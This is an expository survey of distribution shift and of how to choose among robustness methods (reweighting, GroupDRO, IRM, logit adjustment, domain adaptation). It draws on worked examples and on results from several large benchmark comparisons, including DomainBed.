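# Predicting which robustness method will work under an unseen distribution shift

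## Distribution shift, robustness methods and the problem of choosing

A machine-learning model's accuracy on new data depends on how closely that data resembles the examples it was trained on. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and the distribution of data it is used on. Data from any distribution other than the training one is called out-of-distribution (OOD). Shifts are common, occurring for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a wildlife camera is moved to another valley, and they can greatly increase a model's errors. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested an image classifier trained on photographs from ten camera traps, the heat- or motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. The classifier misidentified the animal in 19.06% of new photographs from those ten places, and in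 41.04% of photographs from nine other places in the same region with the same species.

Researchers have proposed many robustness methods, which are training or adaptation procedures meant to keep performance up under distribution shift. Their baseline is standard training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM). It picks the model f with the lowest average loss on the training data, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(xᵢ) is when the true label is yᵢ. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found that the best method varies across datasets and shifts. Someone therefore has to choose a method for each case, often before seeing any of the data the model will be used on.

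### Types of shift

Write X for the input and Y for the label. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

The classical types of shift differ in which factor moves, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives the usual definitions.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

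In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, flu accounts for more of a clinic's patients in January than in July, but its symptoms do not change. A model trained on July's patients will underestimate the probability of flu in January because its predictions reflect July's base rate.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, someone who signs up for a newsletter in March may consider it spam by September, so the correct label for the same text changes. This is perhaps the hardest of the three shifts to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a classifier estimates.

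The definitions of two further types of shift use an attribute A, a recorded property of an example other than its label Y, such as the background of a photograph or the hospital that produced a scan. A spurious correlation is a link between A and Y that holds in training but is unreliable in use. In the simplest case, P_train(Y|A) ≠ P_train(Y) but P_test(Y|A) = P_test(Y), so A carries information about Y in training but none at test time. In a standard example from Beery and colleagues, a commercial image tagger labelled a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence but failed to find cows standing on a beach.

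In the remaining type, an attribute value never occurs in training but does occur at test time, so P_train(A = v) = 0 and P_test(A = v) > 0. Examples are a scan from a hospital that contributed no training data and the camera traps, where the attribute is location. Beery and colleagues found that the mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the higher error. Wiles and colleagues add the condition that training must include at least two other values of A, since a model trained on scans from only one hospital cannot learn that the hospital does not matter. They also study a milder version, low-data drift, in which the value occurs in training but far more rarely than in use.

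Real shifts usually mix these types, and telling them apart from data can be hard.

### Cows and camels

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned the cow on the beach into a thought experiment with two animals. Putting numbers on it makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose the training set has 1,000 photographs:

| | On grass | On sand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
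| Cows | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Camels | 70 | 330 | 400 |

A model that used only the background would answer "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. It would be right on 570 + 330 = 900 photographs, or 90%, but wrong on every cow on sand and every camel on grass. On a balanced test set with 250 photographs of each combination, it would score 50%, the same as random guessing.

Standard training can easily produce something close to this model. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this in a small simulation, where the trained model used the spurious feature to classify most of the examples and memorized the exceptions using random noise in their inputs. It reached perfect training accuracy while still relying on the spurious feature. In the photograph example, the model would use the background to classify 900 images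 and memorize the other 100.

Examples with the same label and attribute form a group, so the dataset has four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which is 0% here. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a real benchmark with the same structure, made by pasting photographs of birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

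Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound on overall accuracy for any new mix of the same four groups, because overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by how common each group is. The bound holds as long as the photographs within each group keep looking as they did. It does not cover photographs outside the four groups, such as a cow on snow.

### What each method changes

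*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) sorts methods for imbalanced classes by whether they change a model's inputs, outputs or internals. The same grouping is a good starting point for understanding robustness methods in general.

Resampling and reweighting change how much each training example counts. Undersampling discards examples from large groups, oversampling repeats examples from small ones, and reweighting keeps the dataset but alters the weights. To give the four groups equal weight, each cow on sand needs a weight of 250/30 ≈ 8.3 and each cow on grass a weight of 250/570 ≈ 0.44. Balancing only the classes does not remove the link between animal and background. Discarding 200 random cows leaves about 380 cows on grass and 20 on sand, and the background rule still classifies 89% of the remaining examples correctly.

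Balancing groups requires attribute labels, or a guess at them. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), retraining on guessed groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% and lowered accuracy on the majority groups by one or two points. This was a single run on one dataset, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the average loss in the worst group, meaning the group where that loss is highest, instead of the average loss over all examples. The background rule has an average error of 10% but a worst-group error of 100%. During training, the method keeps moving weight towards the groups that currently have the highest loss.

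Sagawa and colleagues documented that a large network can fit every training example, which leaves GroupDRO nothing to correct because the loss is near zero on all groups. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where the task is to identify blond hair and blond men are rare, GroupDRO and standard training both scored 41.1% on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every example, GroupDRO rose to 86.7% and standard training fell to 37.8%. The penalty reduces accuracy somewhere, and minimizing average loss reduces it on the small groups. Reweighting has a related weakness, because a model with zero training loss remains optimal however the examples are weighted.

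Logit adjustment changes the outputs. A classifier gives each class y a score, or logit, f_y(x), and predicts the class with the highest. Menon and colleagues subtract a term for how common the class was in training:

f_y(x) − τ · log π_y

Here π_y is the training frequency of class y, and τ is a tuning constant, equal to 1 if the model's probabilities are accurate. The correction works because, by Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) is proportional to P(X|Y) · P(Y), so dividing by P(Y) leaves P(X|Y), which label shift does not change. Suppose the model gives a photograph a 55% probability of being a cow and 45% of being a camel. Dividing by the class frequencies gives 0.55/0.6 ≈ 0.92 for cow and 0.45/0.4 ≈ 1.13 for camel, so the prediction changes to camel. The same correction can go into the loss during training.

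The adjustment is designed for label shift and does not correct the background shortcut, which is a spurious correlation. Of the 640 photographs on grass, 89% show cows, and the adjusted values are 0.89/0.6 ≈ 1.48 for cow and 0.11/0.4 ≈ 0.27 for camel, so every camel on grass is still classified as a cow. *OOD-Chameleon* (Jiang and Teney, 2024) therefore uses a version that favours rare groups, not only rare classes. The adjustment can also overshoot. On the single-cell biology data in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), it found more of the rare cells but had the lowest precision on them of the six losses compared, meaning that the largest share of its rare-class predictions were false alarms.

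Invariance penalties change the internal features. They require data from several domains (or environments), each a source with its own distribution. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features on top of which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment. Its practical version minimizes

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

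where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, Φ is the model and w is a dummy multiplier on its output. If some environment could lower its own loss by changing w, the gradient is not zero and the model pays for it, at a rate set by λ.

Suppose 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another. The right degree of confidence in "grass means cow" then differs between the two countries, so IRM penalises the model for relying on the background. If both countries had the same mix, the background rule would look stable and IRM would keep it, which is why *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) treats variation across training environments as a precondition. If the 1,000 photographs are pooled without country labels, IRM has no separate environments to compare.

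CORAL and DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) also seek features that do not depend on the domain, but they match the distributions of the features rather than the classifier on top. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) adds a loss for the difference between the correlations of a network's features in two domains. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes DANN, which trains a second classifier to predict which domain an input came from and trains the features to make that prediction fail. Both methods can use unlabelled deployment inputs.

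Arjovsky and colleagues object that matching feature distributions across domains can enforce the wrong invariance, because the features that determine the label may be more common in one domain. Suppose that, under label shift, cows make up 60% of the training photographs and 20% of the deployment photographs. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, the model must predict "cow" equally often in both, so a model that was perfect in training would be wrong on at least 40% of the deployment photographs.

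Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples. Some alterations are generic, such as crops and colour changes. Others come from a generative model that changes one attribute and keeps the rest, which could turn a cow on grass into a cow on sand. The benefit depends on how realistic the copies are. In pretraining, the network first learns from a large general dataset, so it may already have features for animal shapes before it sees any cows or camels from the task. Test-time adaptation changes the model after training, using the inputs it receives in use. For example, BN-Adapt uses the new inputs to recompute the averages and variances with which a network normalizes its internal signals.

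### Undersampling the cows and camels

The smallest group has 30 photographs, so undersampling by group keeps 30 of each, 120 in all, and discards 880. The background doesn't predict the animal in those 120, because half of the photographs on each background show cows and half show camels. A model must use another feature to reach low training loss, and the obvious candidate is the animal's shape.

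The drawback is that the network must learn shapes from 60 cows and 60 camels instead of 600 and 400. That may be plenty for a strongly pretrained network, but it is probably far too few for one trained from scratch.

Suppose undersampling produces a model that is right 80% of the time in every group. On the balanced test set, it is more accurate than the background rule, which scores 50%. In a deployment that resembles the training data, it is less accurate than the rule, which scores 90%. The two are equally accurate when the background matches the animal in 80% of photographs. Whether undersampling helps therefore depends on how many examples it leaves, what the network has already learned, and how often the background matches the animal in deployment, which cannot be determined from the training set.

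Discarding data can also help for a reason unrelated to shortcuts. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, analysed linear classifiers that place the boundary midway between the most extreme training examples of two classes. For bell-shaped data, the larger class tends to have more extreme examples. The largest of 30 draws from a normal distribution lies about two standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 570 about three. With classes of these sizes, the boundary therefore shifts roughly half a standard deviation towards the smaller class, and undersampling the larger class to match the smaller moves it back. When groups rather than classes are imbalanced, the boundary tilts. For data with a hard edge, such as a uniform distribution, both classes reach the edge, so undersampling makes no difference.

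Across four benchmarks, Idrissi and colleagues found that undersampling by group raised average worst-group accuracy from 73.5% under standard training to 78.8%, close to GroupDRO's 80.5%, while undersampling by class lowered it to 69.6%. On CivilComments, where the task is to flag toxic online comments, undersampling by class lowered worst-group accuracy from 61.3% to 51.2%. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, undersampling by group reached only 68.9%, compared with GroupDRO's 78.0%.

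### The selection problem

Computer scientists have studied this kind of choice since at least 1976, when John Rice asked which algorithm is likely to perform best for a given problem (Smith-Miles, 2008, *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on meta-learning for algorithm selection*). *Algorithm Selection for Search* describes Rice's model as a set of problems x, measured features f(x) of each problem, a set of candidate algorithms A, a performance measure p(A, x), and a selection map S that takes the features and returns an algorithm. *Algorithm Selection*, from the research network COSEAL, adds a distribution over problems and looks for the map with the best expected performance under it.

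For robustness methods, a problem is a dataset together with the shift it will face. Jiang and Teney describe datasets by numbers that anyone with attribute labels can compute. For the cows and camels, these include the number of photographs (1,000), the share where the background agrees with the animal (0.90), the share showing cows (0.60) and the share with grass in the background (0.64). For each share, 0.5 means no imbalance. They compare standard training, GroupDRO, oversampling, undersampling and logit adjustment, and measure performance by worst-group error. A selection map is any rule that uses such numbers to choose a method, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it from past results.

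Rice considered the choice of features one of the most important and most nebulous parts of the problem. Distribution shift adds a difficulty that his setting did not have. Anyone can time two sorting programs on the same list, but the performance of a robustness method depends on data that may not exist yet. Worst-group error avoids part of this difficulty because it does not depend on how common each group will be in use, but using it still requires assuming that the groups in use are the ones in the training data.

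Algorithm selection, in this sense, happens before anyone trains a model on the dataset. Model selection happens afterwards, when one has trained many models with different methods or settings and keeps the one that does best on held-out validation data. Model selection is safer with the right validation data, but validation data usually comes from the same source as the training data. On validation photographs with the original mix, for example, the background rule scores 90% and a model that recognizes the animal 88% of the time in every group scores 88%, so the better model is discarded. When Idrissi and colleagues chose among trained models by average validation accuracy, without attribute labels to identify the worst group, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

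How much anyone can do about this depends on what they know about the deployment. In the setting usually called domain generalization, they have only training data, so they must rely on the four counts in the table and their beliefs about where the model will be deployed. Resampling, GroupDRO, IRM, augmentation and pretraining can all be used in this setting.

Unlabelled deployment inputs allow what Ganin and colleagues call unsupervised domain adaptation, so CORAL, DANN and test-time adaptation can be used across the actual shift. They also show how the inputs have changed, though this can mislead. If half of the new photographs show grass and half show sand, the background counts are the same whether all the cows are on grass and all the camels on sand, or the other way round. The background rule is always right in the first case and always wrong in the second.

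Even a few labels from deployment remove much of the uncertainty about how well a model will work there. With 40 randomly chosen labelled photographs, a model's accuracy can be estimated to within about 16 percentage points at worst. That is enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 50%, but not to rank two decent methods. The labels can also be used for fine-tuning.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

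Jiang and Teney cite the no-free-lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready (1997) as ruling out any universal solution to the choice of a learning algorithm. For example, a photograph of a cow on snow may resemble nothing in the training set. Logic alone would then allow the correct label to be either "cow" or "camel", and either answer would be right in one case and wrong in the other. If every possible labelling of every unseen input is given the same weight, all methods, including guessing, average 50% accuracy.

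The tie depends on weighting every possible shift equally. No known country has camels shaped like cows, so a method that would fail there loses nothing that matters. Jiang and Teney note that the shifts in real data are not arbitrary, and that learning from examples would be impossible if they were. COSEAL's definition allows for this by including a distribution over problems, which can give more weight to likely shifts. No selection map is good for every conceivable shift, but one may be good for the shifts that tend to occur, such as new hospitals, new seasons and lopsided samples.

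How well such a map works depends on how closely the new shift resembles those used to build it. Jiang and Teney conjecture that a selector trained on enough varied shifts can generalize to new but related shifts within the same range, with no guarantee beyond it.

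## Large comparisons: the best method changes with the shift

A selection map is only worth building if the best method changes between cases, and by enough to matter. Researchers have tested this by training thousands of models under matched conditions. DomainBed, a 2020 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, had suggested that the choice of method made little difference, because carefully tuned standard training did about as well as the specialised methods. Wiles and colleagues then asked whether the result would change if they controlled the type of shift.

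### Three shifts from one model of images

Wiles and colleagues treat each image x as the product of a list of attributes y¹, …, yᴷ, one of which is the label. For a drawing of a heart, the others might be its colour, size and position. The joint distribution then splits into two factors:

p(y¹, …, yᴷ, x) = p(y¹, …, yᴷ) · p(x | y¹, …, yᴷ)

The researchers assume that a shift changes how often each combination of attributes occurs, but not what a given combination, such as a red heart, looks like. This assumption rules out cases where the label changes meaning, such as when a reader comes to regard a newsletter as spam. But it lets them create several shifts from one dataset by leaving out different images.

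The dSprites dataset, for example, consists of drawn hearts, ellipses and squares, which they coloured red, green or blue. To create a spurious correlation, they correlated shape with colour and then added N images in which the two were independent. N must be at least 1, because otherwise the data would not show whether the task is to name the shape or the colour. For low-data drift they kept only N images of some colours, and for unseen data they kept none. Every combination of shape and colour was equally common in the test set.

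They trained more than 85,000 models on six datasets. Four show simple objects in controlled scenes. The other two contain images from real-world settings. Camelyon17 has tissue images from several hospitals, used for detecting tumours, and iWildCam has camera-trap photographs. The 19 methods were five network architectures, four fixed augmentation recipes, one learned augmentation, five domain generalization methods (including IRM, CORAL and DANN), two adaptive methods (including BN-Adapt), pretraining on the ImageNet photo collection, and one other way of learning features in advance.

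Under spurious correlation, the learned augmentation, which used a generative network called CycleGAN to supply the missing combinations of attributes, performed best most consistently. Under low-data drift, pretraining performed best. When attribute values were missing from training altogether, pretraining and the standard ImageNet augmentations ranked highest, and DANN and CycleGAN also did well.

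Pretraining had the best average across datasets because of its results on the four simpler ones. On Camelyon17, where the test hospitals were unseen, augmentation and DANN did best. On iWildCam, where the test locations were unseen, the best methods were two architectures, a vision transformer and a plain multilayer perceptron. These two datasets are the closest to real use, and choosing a method by its average would have meant picking pretraining for both. Individual augmentations were just as inconsistent. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, perhaps because the colour of stained tissue carries information about the cells. Inverting the colours helped on dSprites and hurt on iWildCam. On smaller training sets, the fixed augmentation recipes did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still did well.

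In the main dSprites experiment, the task was to name the shape, some colours were missing from training, and the methods performed differently. When Wiles and colleagues made colour the label and left out some shapes instead, all the methods scored close to 100%, even though the images and the type of shift were the same. Colour is probably so easy to read from the pixels that a network does not need to use the shape. A selection rule based only on the type of shift would therefore miss how hard the label is to learn compared with the attribute that shifts.

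Wiles and colleagues found that none of the 19 methods they tested did best in every case, and no simple rule explained the exceptions. They concluded that nobody can tell in advance, from the dataset alone, which method will do best. That conclusion is stronger than their experiments support, because they did not try to learn a rule from the results, something Jiang and Teney later did.

### Rebalancing helps with some shifts and not others

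In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, online comments, clinical notes and chest X-rays, training over 10,000 models. In their main setting, the algorithms had no attribute labels for training or model selection.

They split an input into core features x_core, which determine the label, and attributes a, which do not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a classifier estimates has three factors:

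P(y|x) = [P(x_core|y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a|y, x_core) / P(a|x_core)] · P(y)

The first factor is the same in training and in use. Spurious correlations and rare attribute values cause errors through the second factor, and class imbalance causes them through the third. Attribute values missing from training form a fourth category of shift.

Yang and colleagues used simple statistics to measure how much of each shift a dataset contains. For spurious correlation, they used 2·I(A;Y) / (H(A) + H(Y)), where H measures how evenly a variable spreads over its values and I measures how much information the attribute A gives about the label Y. The result is 0 if the attribute gives no information about the label and 1 if it determines the label. The cows and camels example scores 0.53. For class imbalance, they divided H(Y) by its maximum, so 1 means the classes are equally common. With 600 cows and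 400 camels, the result is 0.97. The example is mainly a case of spurious correlation, with slight class imbalance. Half of the 12 datasets also mix types of shift. Waterbirds has three of the four types, and they sorted each dataset by its dominant one.

They then split the network into the layers that compute features and the classifier on top, and rebalanced the training data for one part at a time. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with standard training.

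| Part rebalanced | Spurious correlation | Rare attribute values | Class imbalance | Attribute values missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation, standard training apparently learns usable features for the animal's shape, but the classifier relies too heavily on the background. Retraining the classifier on balanced data is enough to correct this. Retraining cannot help with an attribute value that never occurs in training, because there are no examples of it to give more weight to.

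DFR (deep feature reweighting) and CRT (classifier retraining), which retrain only the classifier, had the best averages over the 12 datasets, at 66.2% and 66.1%, compared with 59.9% for standard training. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. But its high average comes from large gains on four datasets, and it did worse than standard training on half of the 12, mostly by one to three points.

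### The ranking changes with the task

A method's rank can also depend on the kind of data it handles. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied models that combine several inputs, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers nine methods (standard training and eight specialized ones), six datasets and 95 pairings of training and test domains. They trained 7,402 networks for it. The tasks are to recognize actions, either filmed in three kitchens (EPIC-Kitchens) or performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters (HAC), to diagnose faults in motors running at different speeds, and to judge sentiment in videos, including a transfer from English to Chinese.

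MBCD, which randomly drops inputs during training so that the network does not rely on just one, did best on kitchen videos with sound, reaching 64.9% compared with 59.8% for standard training. On the motors it came last of the nine, with 69.1%. GMP, which adjusts how strongly each input drives learning, ranked sixth on the kitchen videos and second on the motors. On sentiment, no method beat standard training by even one percentage point.

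Dong and colleagues call the gains over standard training marginal. That description fits sentiment and HAC, where the best method using video and sound gained 2.0 points. It fits less well for the motors, where a method called MOOSA reached 78.2% and standard training reached 69.9%, and for the kitchens, where standard training was last or second to last with every combination of inputs.

A follow-up test supports the claim better. It replaced the convolutional networks with transformers and retested five of the methods. The best gain in the kitchens shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7, and MOOSA fell below standard training on both datasets in the test. So even a gain that looks solid may depend on which network the method is used with, and a selector that ignores the network could recommend the wrong method.

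Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in a different benchmark also named *MMDG-Bench*, paired one multimodal set-up with five domain generalization techniques in two different orders. The resulting ten combinations frequently outperformed existing methods. This is compatible with the previous result, because the comparison was with published specialised methods, and a method can beat those without beating standard training.

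### Whether a method does best on the shift it targets

Many robustness methods have a stated purpose, and the obvious way to choose a method is by that purpose. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in *RobustRLlib* for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their library has 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones, and they tested policies under 273 perturbation settings. Some settings change the dynamics (the physics of the task), such as gravity or motor strength. Others distort what the program observes, alter its actions or delay its signals. Scores run from 0 for a low reference, often a random policy, to 100 for a high one, such as an expert.

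The largest experiment covered 20 algorithms and 220 settings. Robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest shifts, but only 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Part of the lead under mild shifts may come from test conditions that overlapped with training. Domain randomization, which changes the simulator's physics between training episodes, varied gravity by up to 10% on the walking and hopping tasks, and the mildest test settings also changed it by 10%.

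These averages also mix the benefit of a robustness method with the quality of the algorithm underneath it. Chen and colleagues separated the two by comparing each method with its own base algorithm:

| Type of method | Gain over its own base algorithm (95% interval) | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learning rule | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Online, changes the training environment | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
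| Offline, changes the learning rule | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, changes the training data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
| Offline, generates possible futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

Online methods keep interacting with the environment, while offline methods learn from a fixed dataset. A strong base algorithm accounted for about three quarters of the apparent advantage of methods that generate possible futures. Two of the offline rows are based on a single method with a matching base, so they are weak evidence about the type in general.

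Chen and colleagues tested the methods' stated targets in a separate set of 44 settings and concluded that a method's target does not reliably predict where it does best. Their two main examples are DR-SAC and ATLA-SA-PPO. DR-SAC, a form of domain randomization that targets changed dynamics, did best under changed dynamics and also under delays. ATLA-SA-PPO, which trains against an opponent that distorts its observations, did best under distorted observations and also under altered actions.

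In both cases, the stated target was correct but incomplete. Offline methods that generate possible futures also target changed dynamics, and they were the strongest offline methods under that shift. The rule fails when several methods have the same target. RARL, which trains against an opponent that pushes the robot, also targets dynamics but did not perform best when they changed. The stated target seems useful for making a shortlist of methods, but much less useful for choosing among them.

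This evidence is narrower than the total of 273 settings suggests. The 44 settings are 22 disturbances of one simulated hopping robot, each applied to online and offline methods. ATLA-SA-PPO trained for about 5 million steps, versus 2 million for its base algorithm and 1 million for DR-SAC. Chen and colleagues kept the longer schedule because the method's original release used it, but some of ATLA-SA-PPO's lead may come from the extra training.

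Choosing a strong method did not prevent large losses when shifts were combined. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and the strongest offline algorithm under several simultaneous disturbances, on the hopping robot and on a robot arm that pushes objects. Both algorithms fell below half of their undisturbed scores.

### Disagreements that come from the set-up

Some of the variation in these rankings has nothing to do with the shift. For example, Idrissi and colleagues measured 78.0% worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO on MultiNLI, while Yang and colleagues measured 64.1%, which is below standard training. Only Idrissi and colleagues gave the method attribute labels. Without them, GroupDRO can only protect the worst class, so the two papers tested different methods under the same name.

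Baselines vary as well. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 60.0% accuracy on the worst group in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and 69.1% in those of Yang and colleagues. This nine-point gap is larger than most methods' gains. In the comparison by Wiles and colleagues, the baseline networks already oversample rare combinations of attributes, so a method has to improve on resampling to show any gain.

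The rule for model selection can matter more than the method. On six of their datasets, Yang and colleagues compared rules for when to stop training. Stopping at the highest overall validation accuracy left worst-group accuracy an average of 15.0 points below the best possible stopping point. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class left it 1.8 points below, and this rule needs no attribute labels. Two teams using these rules could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same method.

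Two teams that measure success differently could also choose different methods. On a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, Chen and colleagues found two algorithms that both succeeded 99.6% of the time, but one kept the strain on the arm's joints within the limit in 84% of attempts and the other in none. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which means more false alarms for some class. A hospital that wants to avoid false alarms could therefore choose a different model.

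The four studies guard against tuning effects and noise to different degrees:

| Study | Tuning of each method | Training runs per result | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | Sweep over settings | 5 | Headline charts average over six datasets, four of them simple |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 random trials | 3 | Each type of shift rests on a few datasets |
| Dong and colleagues | Default plus 10 random trials | 3 | Few trials for methods with many settings |
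| Chen and colleagues | Separate settings for each algorithm, often for each task | 5 in the main tests | Unequal training length, and one robot for most tests of stated targets |

The small tuning budget used by Dong and colleagues probably favours standard training, because ten random trials cover its few settings better than the many settings of a complicated method. This weakens their argument that the budget cannot explain their result because it handicaps every method equally. Some of the gains they call marginal might be larger with more tuning.

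Noise matters mainly when the differences between methods are small. On HAC with video and sound, MOOSA averaged 70.95% and standard training 68.93% across three runs, with standard deviations of 1.26 and 1.59. The lead is probably real, because MOOSA and another method, SimMMDG, took the top two places in every run. The order of the methods in the middle changed from run to run. Worst-group accuracy can be noisier still, because the worst group may be tiny. On NICO++, a set of photographs in varied surroundings, several methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in every run. The worst group therefore probably has only a handful of test images, so a single image could move a method several places.

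These four studies are more careful than most. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) surveys work on probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal signals. No two of the surveyed papers used the same combination of OOD datasets, 54% tested only one type of shift, and 61% left out strong supervised baselines. With evaluations this different, papers that seem to contradict each other may not actually disagree.

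None of this accounts for the main pattern. Each study tested its methods on the same data, and MBCD ranked first on the kitchens and last on the motors under a single protocol. Tuning also can't easily explain the effect of swapping colour and shape on dSprites, since all 19 methods solved the swapped task.

### What a perfect choice would gain

The published results also show how much a selector could gain. The upper limit is set by oracle selection, which picks the method that does best on the test data and is impossible in practice. The table compares oracle selection with two policies that involve no selection. It uses the 12 datasets of Yang and colleagues and the ten combinations of task and inputs for which Dong and colleagues trained on several domains.

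| | Always standard training | Always the best single method | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, average worst-group accuracy | 59.9% | 66.2% (DFR) | 68.6% |
| Dong and colleagues, average accuracy | 63.9% | 67.4% (MOOSA) | 68.0% |

Most of the available gain comes from replacing standard training with one good method everywhere. Choosing a method separately for each dataset adds 2.4 points in one study and 0.6 in the other, and even these gains are probably overestimates, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Hindsight also inflates the figures in the middle column, since nobody knew beforehand that DFR or MOOSA would have the best average. MOOSA lost its advantage when the networks changed.

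A bad choice of method lowers performance more than a perfect choice raises it. LfF (learning from failure), which is also designed to protect rare groups, averaged 52.9% across Yang and colleagues' datasets, seven points below standard training. On CheXpert, it scored 13.7%, compared with 41.7% for standard training and 75.8% for DFR. A selector that avoided such failures would be useful even if it never found the best method.

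Averages also hide how much the benefit of choosing the best method varies between datasets. Yang and colleagues tested methods on two large sets of chest X-rays, where the task was to detect any disease. The best method beat standard training by 34.1 points on CheXpert but by only 0.1 on MIMIC-CXR. Both sets have rare attribute values, but only CheXpert also has strong class imbalance, the type of shift where rebalancing the classifier helped most. Choosing a method carefully would therefore be worth the effort on CheXpert but not on MIMIC-CXR, and in this case the class frequencies in the training data give some indication of that difference.

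Instead of choosing a different method, one could collect more varied data. Dong and colleagues compared the two for standard training. Going from one training kitchen to two raised accuracy by 8.5 points, compared with 5.1 for switching to the best method. On HAC, adding a second training domain raised accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the best switch. On the motors, going from one operating speed to three raised it by 27.3 points, compared with 8.3 for the best switch.

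Pretraining on web data had effects just as large, in both directions. On HAC, the image model CLIP reached 91.1% without any training on the task. That was twenty points above the best of the nine methods and close to the 92.8% of a network trained on the test domain. On the kitchen videos, the best of the five pretrained models that Dong and colleagues tried reached 39.7%, twenty points below standard training.

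## The case for standard training on a strong pretrained model

If better data or a better pretrained network changes accuracy more than switching methods does, one reasonable policy is to skip the choice of method and fine-tune the strongest pretrained network available in the standard way. The time saved can go to collecting data and raising ordinary validation accuracy. This policy requires no attribute labels and no guess about the coming shift. It also avoids the risk of picking a specialised method that does far worse than standard training, as LfF did on chest X-rays. Standard training need not be best on every shift, as long as the exceptions are hard to spot in advance and the gains from finding them are small.

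### DomainBed

Much of the evidence for this view comes from DomainBed, the test suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz presented in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). The published version covers fourteen algorithms, up from nine in a 2020 preprint, including standard training, GroupDRO, IRM, CORAL and DANN.

Two of its seven image datasets contain handwritten digits, rotated in one and coloured in the other. In the coloured set, Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label, but the correlation reverses in one domain. PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet show objects in different styles, such as photographs and clip art, and DomainNet has 345 classes. VLCS combines four older photo collections, and TerraIncognita contains camera-trap photographs. Each experiment holds out one domain for testing and trains on the others.

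Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned every algorithm with 20 random settings per test domain. They repeated the study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, training 58,000 models in all. On all but the digit datasets, every algorithm started from ResNet-50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets for five of the algorithms, under three rules for picking a model.

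| | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| GroupDRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |

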